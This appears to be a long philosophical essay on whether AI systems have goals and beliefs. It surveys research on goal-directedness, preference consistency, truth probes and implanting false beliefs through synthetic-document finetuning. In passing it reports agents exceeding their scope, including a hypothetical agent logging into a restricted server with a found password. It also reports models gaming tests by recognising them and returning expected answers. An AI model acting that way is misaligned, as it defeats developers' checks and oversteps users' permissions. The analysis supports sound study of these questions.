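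AI agents with stored notes already have a simple kind of history, so the condition about new goals is now the harder one to meet. An AI agent told to watch a patient's temperature may set itself the task of checking the thermometer's battery, but this new task is only a means to the one it received. The monkey's interest in stones may also have begun as a means to food. It becomes a separate goal if the monkey keeps cracking things when it isn't hungry. Researchers could apply the same test to a machine by withdrawing the original task and seeing whether the machine continues the new one.

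### More permissive accounts

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin (2024) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning already meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks they can also act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures.

Reinforcement might matter because the consequences of a program's past behaviour then help to explain what it does now. A program learning its way through a maze, for example, turns left at the second corner because turning left there led to a reward in earlier attempts. Training on human text lacks this feature, since the next token in the text stays the same whatever the network predicts.

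If this is the right distinction, the original GPT-3 was a poor test of whether AI systems have goals because, unlike current chatbots, it had not gone through reinforcement learning. A defender of the tool view might object that a chatbot's weights no longer change while people use it, so it has stopped learning from consequences. But Shelby also acts on what he learned before his injury, and it would be odd to say he lost all his goals when he lost the ability to form new memories.

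Barandiaran and Almendros would object that the reward is external and that the program doesn't care about it. Their objection is about whether the program has anything at stake, whereas Butlin's account is mainly about what guides its behavior. Both could be right, since the maze program follows a goal but has nothing to lose.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) treats agency as a profile rather than a yes-or-no question. It assesses a system's goal-directedness, autonomy, ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. A chess program plans well but can affect only the board. An AI agent that can send messages and run commands can affect much more, even if it plans less well.

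van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold on the grounds that we treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. The owner of a cat that pushes things off tables learns to anticipate this and stops leaving mugs there. However, people also stop leaving mugs on a wobbly table. A profile seems better for predicting what a system will do, but it leaves the tool view's question open, because nobody has said how much agency a system needs before it deserves credit for a correct answer.

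### People did not choose their first goals

People get needs from natural selection, and few choose their first language or childhood religion. These facts are a problem for the second step of Montemayor's argument, because if a goal cannot be one's own when it came from elsewhere, people have hardly any goals of their own.

A tool theorist can reply that evolution has no purposes, so a hungry person isn't serving evolution's ends, whereas a company builds a model to serve its own purposes. The difference is real, but it doesn't settle who has the goal, because a goal can come from other people and serve their needs without being only theirs. For example, breeders spent generations selecting sheepdogs for their urge to herd because farmers needed to move sheep, but the urge still belongs to the dogs.

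Another reply is that people can revise their goals. Montemayor emphasizes that humans constantly change and reorganize their preferences. For example, a farmer's daughter brought up to love farming may leave for the city at eighteen. A sheepdog can do very little of this. But if having goals required the ability to revise them extensively, many animals would lack goals too, yet Montemayor says that gorillas have genuine motivations, preferences and goals.

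He could also appeal to control, since he considers a system automated if it only does what people tell it to do. But conscripts follow orders they would never have chosen and still have their own goals, which become obvious when they desert. To show that an obedient AI system has no goals, a tool theorist would need evidence that it has nothing comparable to a conscript's wish to go home.

The best remaining reply appeals to what is at stake for the system itself. A sheepdog that never gets to herd becomes restless and unhappy, while a chatbot that nobody uses is in no distress, as far as anyone can tell. But Montemayor can't easily treat distress as the relevant difference, because he holds that epistemic agency doesn't require conscious experience. He needs an account of stakes that doesn't depend on feeling, such as the one based on self-maintenance. Whether stakes depend on feeling or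 on self-maintenance, the origin of the goal no longer matters.

### A formal measure of goal-directedness

Guidance is easier to investigate than stakes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

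Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. To find out how strongly this behaviour is directed at the cheese, the calculation goes like this:

1. Assign a utility to each result, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy measures randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it pursues the cheese.
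3. Choose the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Compare this prediction with a random guess.

In this case, the behaviours in the second step have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese, and 0 means it moves at random. The best prediction for this mouse has β = log 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction assigns to the mouse's moves is

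0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last mouse gets the maximum score because it never moves towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, since such perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can give a negative score to behaviour that is worse than chance.

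Doubling all the utilities doesn't change a system's score on this measure, because the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a mouse that made ten such choices perfectly would score about 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed rather than random, and ten correct choices are better evidence than one. If the goal is unknown, researchers can search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour.

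However, a thermostat that always turned the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one would also get the maximum score possible with two options. The measure therefore supports the permissive side only on guidance. It doesn't show whether a manufacturer chose the temperature or whether the thermostat has anything to lose.

### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples change the story about the mouse:

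- There is no cheese. A mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about now behave in the same way.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.
- A black hole takes the cheese's place, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse was "collecting" black holes depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

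MacDermott and colleagues can answer the first two cases because their measure gives 0 when a system cannot affect the result. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in that situation, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that does not. They say such technical problems could easily be solved. One solution is to measure a system's capabilities separately from its goals.

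Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. For any goal we ascribe, a slightly more specific one fits the same behaviour.

They also put two mice in the grid, each watching the other. If both want the same piece of cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do. One mouse might move away from the cheese as a bluff, or because it has a poor sense of smell. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so researchers have to simplify it by making assumptions about how the mice reason.

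These difficulties remain when researchers look inside a system. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from models' internal activity, using models trained with different kinds of reward as examples. But the classifiers depend on which examples the researchers counted as goal-directed, and Rajcic and Søgaard think they still cannot distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

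This conclusion is correct in one sense, since there is no score until someone specifies the options and utilities. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still measure it. Experiments can also resolve some of the ambiguity. If researchers replace the cheese with nuts and the mouse still comes running, it was probably looking for food.

The argument also does little to support the tool view. If there is no objective fact about whether a language model has goals, the same should hold for mice and people. A tool theorist who accepted the argument could no longer claim, as a matter of fact, that people have goals and machines do not.

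### How fully models pursue a given goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how far a system uses its abilities for a task, separately from how capable it is. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method first estimates the system's capabilities in controlled conditions, then works out the best it could do with them and compares that with what it actually does.

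We can express the comparison as a ratio. In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks. Separate tests of how well it measures and stacks blocks show that it could reach 50 cm. Random stacking would reach 20 cm. If the model builds a 41 cm tower, it has achieved (41 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.7 of the possible improvement over random stacking.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, cognitive effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts changed it only moderately.

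A person who scores low might be bored or prefer to do something else. It would be premature to conclude this about a model, because training could have taught it to stop after a reasonable-looking answer. The consistency across tasks is more informative, because it suggests that how strongly a model pursues its goal is a fairly stable feature of the model and not just of the instructions. But the researchers supplied every goal, so the results cannot show that a model has any other goals.

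### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in AI models that nobody had assigned in the prompt. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

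Since a model may answer differently on different occasions, they recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then fitted a statistical model in which the value of an outcome varies around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If μ is 1 for x and 0 for y, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If values of μ and σ² predict the model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

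Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles in the models' preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, which make a consistent ranking impossible. With random answers, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report cases in which models valued themselves above people.

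The result is good evidence that the answers are not random echoes of the training data, but much weaker evidence that the models want anything. A supermarket price list ranks thousands of items without a cycle, yet it has no preferences. A model could similarly have learned one fairly consistent ranking from human writing and feedback. It has never owned a parrot, and it gives up nothing when it answers a question about parrots.

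The format of the questions can also affect the answers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that judgments can vary with context and framing, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always chose the first option would produce an even split, which looks like indifference. This method accounts for the order of the options, but not for every other change in wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences of leading models were very unstable when the questions were presented differently.

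Psychologists have known for decades that people's choices also change with wording, yet people still have preferences. We are usually convinced of a person's preferences when her choices in life match her answers. Someone who says she loves the sea, moves to the coast and swims every morning has given much better evidence than a questionnaire could. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences. Comparable evidence for a model would be that it gave something up in its work to bring about the outcomes it had ranked highly.

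They also changed these preferences by retraining a model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training. This fits the claim that a model's values come from people, but it doesn't show that the model has no values, since children also have values that come from their upbringing.

### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) tested what six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google do without a task. In 18 trials, he ran them in a continuous loop with lasting memory and feedback from their own earlier output.

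The agents kept acting, and their behaviour fell into three patterns. Some worked on projects over many cycles, some methodically investigated their own thinking, and some developed theories about their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every trial.

This is some evidence of dispositions that don't come from a user's instructions. However, running a model in a loop that keeps prompting it differs from leaving a person alone, because the model has to produce text, while a person can sit and do nothing. Human writing also contains many stories about machines that wonder what they are, so a model in this situation may continue such a story.

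Szeider's agents also had no assigned task, so the trials could not show whether any of them would do worse on one to pursue its project. If an agent gave up nothing for its project, the project would look more like default behavior than a goal.

### Acting beyond the assigned scope

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted beyond their assigned scope. A system can exceed its instructions by pursuing the goal it was given too far, so these incidents do not prove that the agents had goals of their own. Mazeika and colleagues recall a classic example from AI safety, in which a machine told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. The machine's only goal is to make dinner, and it lacks the many other concerns that would stop a person.

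Suppose an AI agent monitoring a patient's temperature needs a medical guideline on a restricted server, so it finds a password and logs in without being asked to. If it stops once it has the guideline, and never enters such servers when its tasks don't require it, the intrusion was a means to the assigned goal. If it enters them during unrelated tasks, even when this makes its work worse, the assigned goal no longer explains its behavior.

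Being outside human control isn't enough to show that a machine is autonomous either. A car whose brakes have failed is out of control, but it has no goal of its own. Even if Montemayor is right that genuine intelligence puts a machine partly beyond our control, a machine can be beyond our control without being intelligent.

Still, these cases can count against the tool view. Suppose that developers want working code and reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to aim at passing the tests, and write code that recognizes them and returns the expected answers without doing the real work. The developers chose the reward, but neither they nor the user wanted this result. If the tendency persists across tasks and instructions, it guides the system towards something that serves nobody's needs. So although the first step of the argument is true, because people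 did choose the problem, the data and the objective, the conclusion that every success serves a human need is false.

A defender can drop that conclusion and still claim that nothing is at stake for the model. The model would then be a faulty tool, like a thermometer stuck at 37 °C. But a stuck thermometer gives the same reading whatever the temperature, whereas the model finds new ways to pass new tests. This makes it reasonable to say that the model has a goal that guides its behaviour, even if it has nothing to gain from reaching it.

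## Whether language models have beliefs

A model that finds new ways to pass new tests seems to need beliefs as well as a goal, because it has to represent what will pass each test. According to the tool view, it has neither. People usually deny that language models have beliefs on the grounds that they only predict the next token.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that a system trained to predict text never comes to use states that represent how things are. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call the argument without this premise a mistake, because it infers how a system achieves its training objective from the objective itself. Natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, yet it produced humans, who track the truth about at least some subjects some of the time.

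Similarly, a language model may give "fever" a high probability because it associates the word with numbers like 39, or because it represents 39.2 °C as above normal. We can find out which only from evidence about the trained network.

### Shanahan and the pot of water

In *Talking about Large Language Models*, one of the best-known sceptical papers, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan says that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. By "bare-bones" he means the network alone, without the program that turns it into a chatbot.

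In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob understands that Alice wants to know something and that his answer will affect what she believes. He could also look at a map, ask a friend or debate the answer. The network behind the chatbot calculates which words are likely to come next. It does the same kind of calculation for Neil Armstrong, who walked on the Moon, and for Frodo Baggins, who returned to the Shire only in a novel. Shanahan accepts that a network contains knowledge, but an encyclopedia also contains knowledge without believing anything.

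The example shows that the training task is the same for fact and fiction. The network may still have to distinguish them, because text in a guidebook to Surrey continues differently from text in a Tolkien encyclopedia. Shanahan makes the stronger claim that none of the network's internal mechanisms can be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This is the same missing premise as before, and researchers can test it.

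Shanahan's argument about correction is better. He thinks nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the believer can update beliefs in light of evidence from that world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) gives the example of asking someone whether a pot is full of water. Unlike a simple chatbot, a person can walk over, look in and report back. He regards such scenes, in which someone finds something out and then speaks and acts differently, as the original setting for the word "belief".

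He also explains that he never meant that models cannot have beliefs because they are "just" predictors. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He considers it misleading for a bare network, which does nothing by itself, and natural, if loose, for a chatbot. In his view, it becomes more apt as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a body, real or virtual.

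Developers have already made some progress in this direction. An AI agent that reads a patient's thermometer every hour and updates its report when the reading changes does something like looking into the pot. People also believe many things they have never checked in person, and few who can find Burundi on a map have been there. Shanahan requires only a general ability to correct beliefs, and a system with a camera and a search engine has at least part of that ability. His condition doesn't include needs or goals either, so it supports the tool view only temporarily.

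### Libraries and librarians

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a different defence of the tool view. They call it "bibliotechnism", the view that models are like libraries, which pass on what authors thought, rather than like librarians, who have thoughts of their own. They trace it to Alison Gopnik, one of the researchers who classify large models as cultural technologies.

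If models are like libraries, their words can have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet. A photocopy of her page, even one made by accident, also refers to him because its words get their meaning from hers.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's text can inherit its meaning from human writers even when nobody has written its sentences before. They describe a very simple program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swaps in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because the program copied the name from one place and the structure from another. A program that drew words at random might also produce a sensible sentence, but they judge that this would be a fluke and the sentence would mean nothing. Language models, by contrast, produce intelligible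 text because people wrote intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and then give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things named are new too. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this, but left it to others to establish how reliably they can.

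If the model has no intentions, somebody else's must connect the name with Robespierre. They consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably invent names too.
- The developers. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But another team might have built the same network merely to measure how probable sentences are, and Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that its words would then mean nothing.
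- The user who asked for the name. But suppose a random generator happened to produce the same request. "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. They find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also find a meaning in marks that the wind has made in sand.

The answer about developers is stronger than "Knowledge Tools and Knowledge Producers" allows. Suppose a hospital program replaces patients' names with random codes before a study. The hospital's decision to use codes is enough to make the code K-417 refer to a particular patient, although nobody chose it for her and the program intends nothing. However, the hospital program keeps a list that pairs codes with patients, whereas ChatGPT had to keep its description of Starlight consistent with Robespierre's life without any such list. Something in the system connected Starlight with Robespierre, but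 that connection need not have been an intention.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that an intention is the simplest explanation. If we suppose the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict its answers to many further questions about Starlight, which we could hardly do by examining billions of weights. For an interpretationist, to have an intention is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained this way.

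They don't claim to have proved interpretationism. Their conclusion is that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs. If I stands for interpretationism, then

P(beliefs) = P(I) × P(beliefs | I) + P(not I) × P(beliefs | not I)

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. She thinks the probability that models have beliefs is 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false, so her overall probability is 0.19. If the Starlight case raises the 0.4 to 0.7 and changes nothing else, her overall probability rises to 0.28. The case is evidence for her that models have beliefs, but she should still think it more likely that they don't.

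### Three theories of belief

Interpretationism has two main rivals. Representational theories identify a belief with an internal state, while dispositional theories identify it with a tendency to act, speak and react in certain ways. On the dispositional view, a doctor's belief that her patient has a fever includes a tendency to be surprised by a normal reading.

Under representational theories of belief, we have to look inside a language model to tell whether it has beliefs. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of several leading accounts of representation. They think beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have such dispositions.

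A dispositionalist will probably give a mixed verdict. A chatbot has many of the verbal dispositions of someone who believes that 39.2 °C is a fever, and an AI agent that alerts the doctor has some of the practical ones. It is less clear whether either has anything that corresponds to surprise. A model whose answer changes with the wording of the question has a weaker disposition than the doctor does.

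Interpretationism is the view most favourable to models, and critics object that it attributes beliefs to almost anything, even a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" to warm it. Lederman and Mahowald reply on the interpretationist's behalf that an explanation by beliefs and desires must be simpler than its rivals without losing much accuracy. We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but gravity explains this just as simply and predicts more. The thermostat is closer to this case than to that of a woman buying a coffee, whose wish for coffee explains her action far more usefully than a description of her cells would.

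This reply has the awkward consequence that if engineers one day found a short mechanical explanation of the Starlight answers, the model would apparently turn out to have had no intention, although nothing about it would have changed. An interpretationist can answer that the mechanical explanation was always the best one available and we had not found it. But then our current ignorance of how models work is a poor reason to be confident that they have beliefs.

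None of these theories requires consciousness at the outset. In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) credits David Chalmers with the observation that the question about machines' attitudes becomes tractable only if we don't start by requiring consciousness or a mind. Chalmers has also proposed the term "quasi-belief" for a state we can ascribe based on behaviour, whether or not it is a belief in the full sense. Researchers can study quasi-beliefs without waiting for philosophers to agree, but this doesn't settle whether a quasi-belief is enough for knowledge.

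Decision theorists use "belief" in an even thinner sense, for the probabilities that an agent reports or that its choices imply. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, the blogger Jessica imagines a speaker who wants to study models' "beliefs" in this sense. The audience rejects the word, then rejects "subjective distributions" and "representation", and finally objects to "internal" states because the word implies an inside. Jessica adds in the comments that she doesn't favour using "beliefs" casually for whatever a model professes. The speaker could have avoided most of these objections by saying which properties of belief the experiment would test.

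### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein try to find beliefs by looking inside the model, because the usual ways of measuring belief from outside work badly on models. To find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely, an economist can have her choose between a bet that pays a dollar if the first is true and one that pays a dollar if the second is. A model can't collect the dollar, and the prospect of winning it may not affect its choice. But researchers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

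Their main instrument is a probe, a small separate program that receives numbers from inside the network while the model processes a statement. The probe uses only these numbers, not the statement itself, to estimate whether the model treats the statement as true. Suppose that a probe gives a probability of 0.96 for "A temperature of 39.2 °C is a fever." (All the probe's figures here are invented.) Herrmann and Levinstein want the state behind that figure to meet four conditions, each a matter of degree, before we say that the model believes the statement.

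The accuracy condition requires a probe's results to be usually correct on settled matters that the model has had every chance to learn, but not on questions such as free will or the economy in 2050. The reason for the condition is that beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and false beliefs would rarely do that.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any convenient list of facts. It might instead be detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether the statement is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not been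 detecting truth.

Coherence requires the figures to fit together. The statement that 39.2 °C is *not* a fever should get about 0.04, and a paraphrase of the original should get about 0.96. Combinations of statements have to fit too. By the laws of probability,

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If the probe gives 0.98 to "Paris is in France", it should give between 0.94 and 0.96 to "A temperature of 39.2 °C is a fever and Paris is in France". Giving it 0.70 would be incoherent. But coherent probabilities might describe the world of a novel, so coherence isn't enough by itself either.

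Uniformity requires that a probe trained on statements about cities, say, also work on statements about fevers. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that networks sometimes represent truth differently in affirmative and negative statements, even when both are about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include the condition partly for researchers' convenience, since without it nobody could read a model's beliefs on a new subject. We don't know that human brains represent all truths in one way, so a model that failed this condition might still have beliefs that were hard to find.

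The condition of use is the closest to the ordinary idea of belief, because it requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Researchers can test this by pushing the state from "true" towards "false" without changing the text. For example, a parent might tell the model that her son's temperature is 39.2 °C and that his nursery turns away children with a fever, then ask whether he can go today. If the model answers no before the change and yes afterwards, it was using the state. The change should not affect its answers about unrelated topics such as Paris, since otherwise the researchers may have damaged the network.

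To test whether a model used the internal states that seemed to mark truth, Marks and Tegmark altered those states and checked whether the model became worse at labelling statements as true or false. Such use is much harder to test in open conversation. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four conditions. If none does, they think talk of models' beliefs won't be very useful. None of the conditions refers to a need, so a system could in principle meet them all and still lack needs, which are what Montemayor cares about most.

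### Implanting a false belief

Another way to find out how a model holds a claim is to give it one that it would never have picked up by itself. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C) instead of 350 °F (about 175 °C). They compared three methods:

- Prompting: they put the most convincing text they could find, out of 20 candidates, into the model's instructions.
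- Mechanistic editing: they altered the particular weights that seemed to store the original fact.
- Synthetic document finetuning: they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the claim was true, then trained the test model on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then measured how deeply the model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, held each claim. To test the claim about baking temperatures, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. These tasks aren't directly about baking temperatures, but a model that believed the claim would answer as if the higher temperature were correct. Prompted and finetuned models generally used the false claims in such tasks, while mechanistic editing usually failed to make models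 do so.

The researchers tested whether prompted and finetuned models would keep a false claim when challenged. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the finetuned models usually kept it and sometimes argued that the second model should accept it too. Longer reasoning made little difference. One finetuned Qwen model's reasoning brought up and weighed the common advice to bake at 350 °F, but its answer was still 450 °F.

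Plausible false claims were much easier to implant than implausible ones. It was easy to implant a false report about an event after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, but much harder to implant the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. We might say that the model half believed the law, or believed it only while doing physics. People can be like this too, as when someone who knows the statistics on air travel grips the armrest at take-off.

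The internal evidence is less clear. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure. So a model may not firmly believe a claim even when a probe classifies it as true.

Slocum and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the false claims from the true ones. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the training data ended and three of the five from before it. Even when a probe can detect a false claim, though, the model may still believe it. One probe the researchers examined seemed to respond partly to how normal or surprising a text was, and synthetic documents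 contain more words that express surprise.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever its instructions list as a fact. They finetuned it on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, its "belief rate" for the new facts was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, compared with 0.09 for the original model. But when users pushed back, it abandoned the facts more easily than a model finetuned on a single fact.

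In these figures, Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if it follows the fact and doesn't mention the instructions as its source. The original model scored so low largely because it almost always said where a fact had come from when it went along with it. But a patient who says "according to the leaflet, I should take this with food" may well believe the leaflet. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, and they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust.

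They therefore also translated the network's intermediate states into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model was answering. The original model's states produced many such words when the tag contained a falsehood. The trained model's states produced about as few as when it was recalling true facts. This is better evidence than the answers alone, because nobody had rewarded the model for its internal states.

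Training a model to assert something doesn't always make the model represent it as true. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained a model on examples that told it to assert a false fact and never admit that it was false, then used a truth probe to measure how far the true statement still outweighed the false one inside the model. The more the truth outweighed the falsehood, the more misaligned the model's answers were on two separate sets of questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 across the facts. This gap between what a model asserts and what it represents as true seems to be connected with its behaviour elsewhere, and a random generator of plausible sentences would have no such gap.

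### Is the system uncertain, or only its data?

A believer can also be unsure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that language models have no monitor of their own uncertainty. A model does calculate a probability for every token, but that probability is not a degree of confidence in a claim. If a model gives 0.5 to "flu" as the next word and 0.4 to "influenza", the probability is split between two words for the same illness, so the 0.5 doesn't show doubt about which illness it is.

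Rosa distinguishes uncertainty in a system's information from uncertainty in the system itself. Someone may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet when his evidence leaves the question open. Conversely, someone may doubt that he could learn Italian despite excellent evidence that he could. Machines can show the same mismatch. People who label product reviews might disagree about whether "Thanks a lot" is sincere or sarcastic, and a network trained on their labels might still classify such a review as sincere, with no uncertainty of its own.

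The question is more complicated when a network is part of a larger system. In another of Rosa's examples, a network is 85% confident of something, and the program around it treats anything above 80% as true. The whole system then reasons and acts as if the matter were settled. We could say that the system is uncertain and ignores its own uncertainty. Rosa prefers to say that it isn't uncertain at all, because the 85% figure doesn't have the effects of uncertainty, such as making the system hesitate.

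One advantage of his answer is that it gives a clear rule for systems with several parts. If two networks disagree and the program always follows the confident one, the other's uncertainty doesn't make the whole system uncertain. But the rule has to take into account what a system does as well as what it says. A doctor whose hospital tells her to avoid words like "perhaps" may sound certain about a diagnosis and still order another test. Her uncertainty is real because it affects what she does next. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" out of politeness and then proceeds as if it were sure isn't uncertain in Rosa's sense. An AI agent that retakes a patient's temperature after an odd reading may be uncertain in that sense.

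### Whose belief is it?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval physician, and it says that a patient's fever comes from too much yellow bile. Nobody would conclude that the model believes this. The user then asks it to stop playing the physician, and it says that the fever probably comes from an infection. The model may still be playing a role, because developers have trained it to play a helpful, well-informed assistant. Any belief in infections may belong to that character, just as the belief in yellow bile belonged to the physician.

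In 2023, Shanahan and two co-authors proposed describing chatbots as role-playing characters. He later remarked that this lets us use human terms for them with some impunity, since we can say what a character believes without saying that anything really believes it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) also mentions the idea and notes that many models will discuss their own supposed consciousness. If the role-play description is right, it is the character that claims to be conscious.

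A human actor keeps his own beliefs while playing a part. To play a physician from the past convincingly, he has to know what physicians used to think, but he doesn't forget modern medicine on stage. Researchers could look for something similar in a model by asking it to play that physician, a modern doctor and a doctor who lies. If the same internal state represented infection as the cause of an illness in all three roles, and the model used that state to work out which answer would be a lie, it would be reasonable to ascribe the belief to the model. If the model used entirely separate states for each role, it would have no beliefs of its own beyond those of the characters.

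The implanted facts provide some evidence of this kind. A model that is only following instructions could abandon them as easily as it could stop playing a character, which is roughly what happened when Slocum and colleagues put pressure on the prompted models. Finetuning changed the model's answers even after they told it to ignore its training and answer honestly, as we would expect if the documents had altered something common to many characters. But telling the model to say what it "actually believes" may simply have led it to play another character, a candid one. Sutradhar and Roger say they want a model that treats the fact as known and doesn't merely play a believer. Rewarding it for never mentioning the source can't guarantee this, because a model that was only playing a believer could also avoid mentioning the source.

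The comparison with fiction also fails when a character's answers are true of the real world. Conan Doyle invented all of Sherlock Holmes's successes, but a chatbot playing a doctor can correctly diagnose a real patient whom none of its developers has heard of. If the doctor is only a fiction, it can't explain that success, so the explanation has to include whatever the system itself represents about fevers and infections.

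## Whether AI systems produce new knowledge

Anything a chatbot represents about fevers probably comes from doctors who wrote it down. The tool view would be harder to defend if an AI system discovered something nobody had known.
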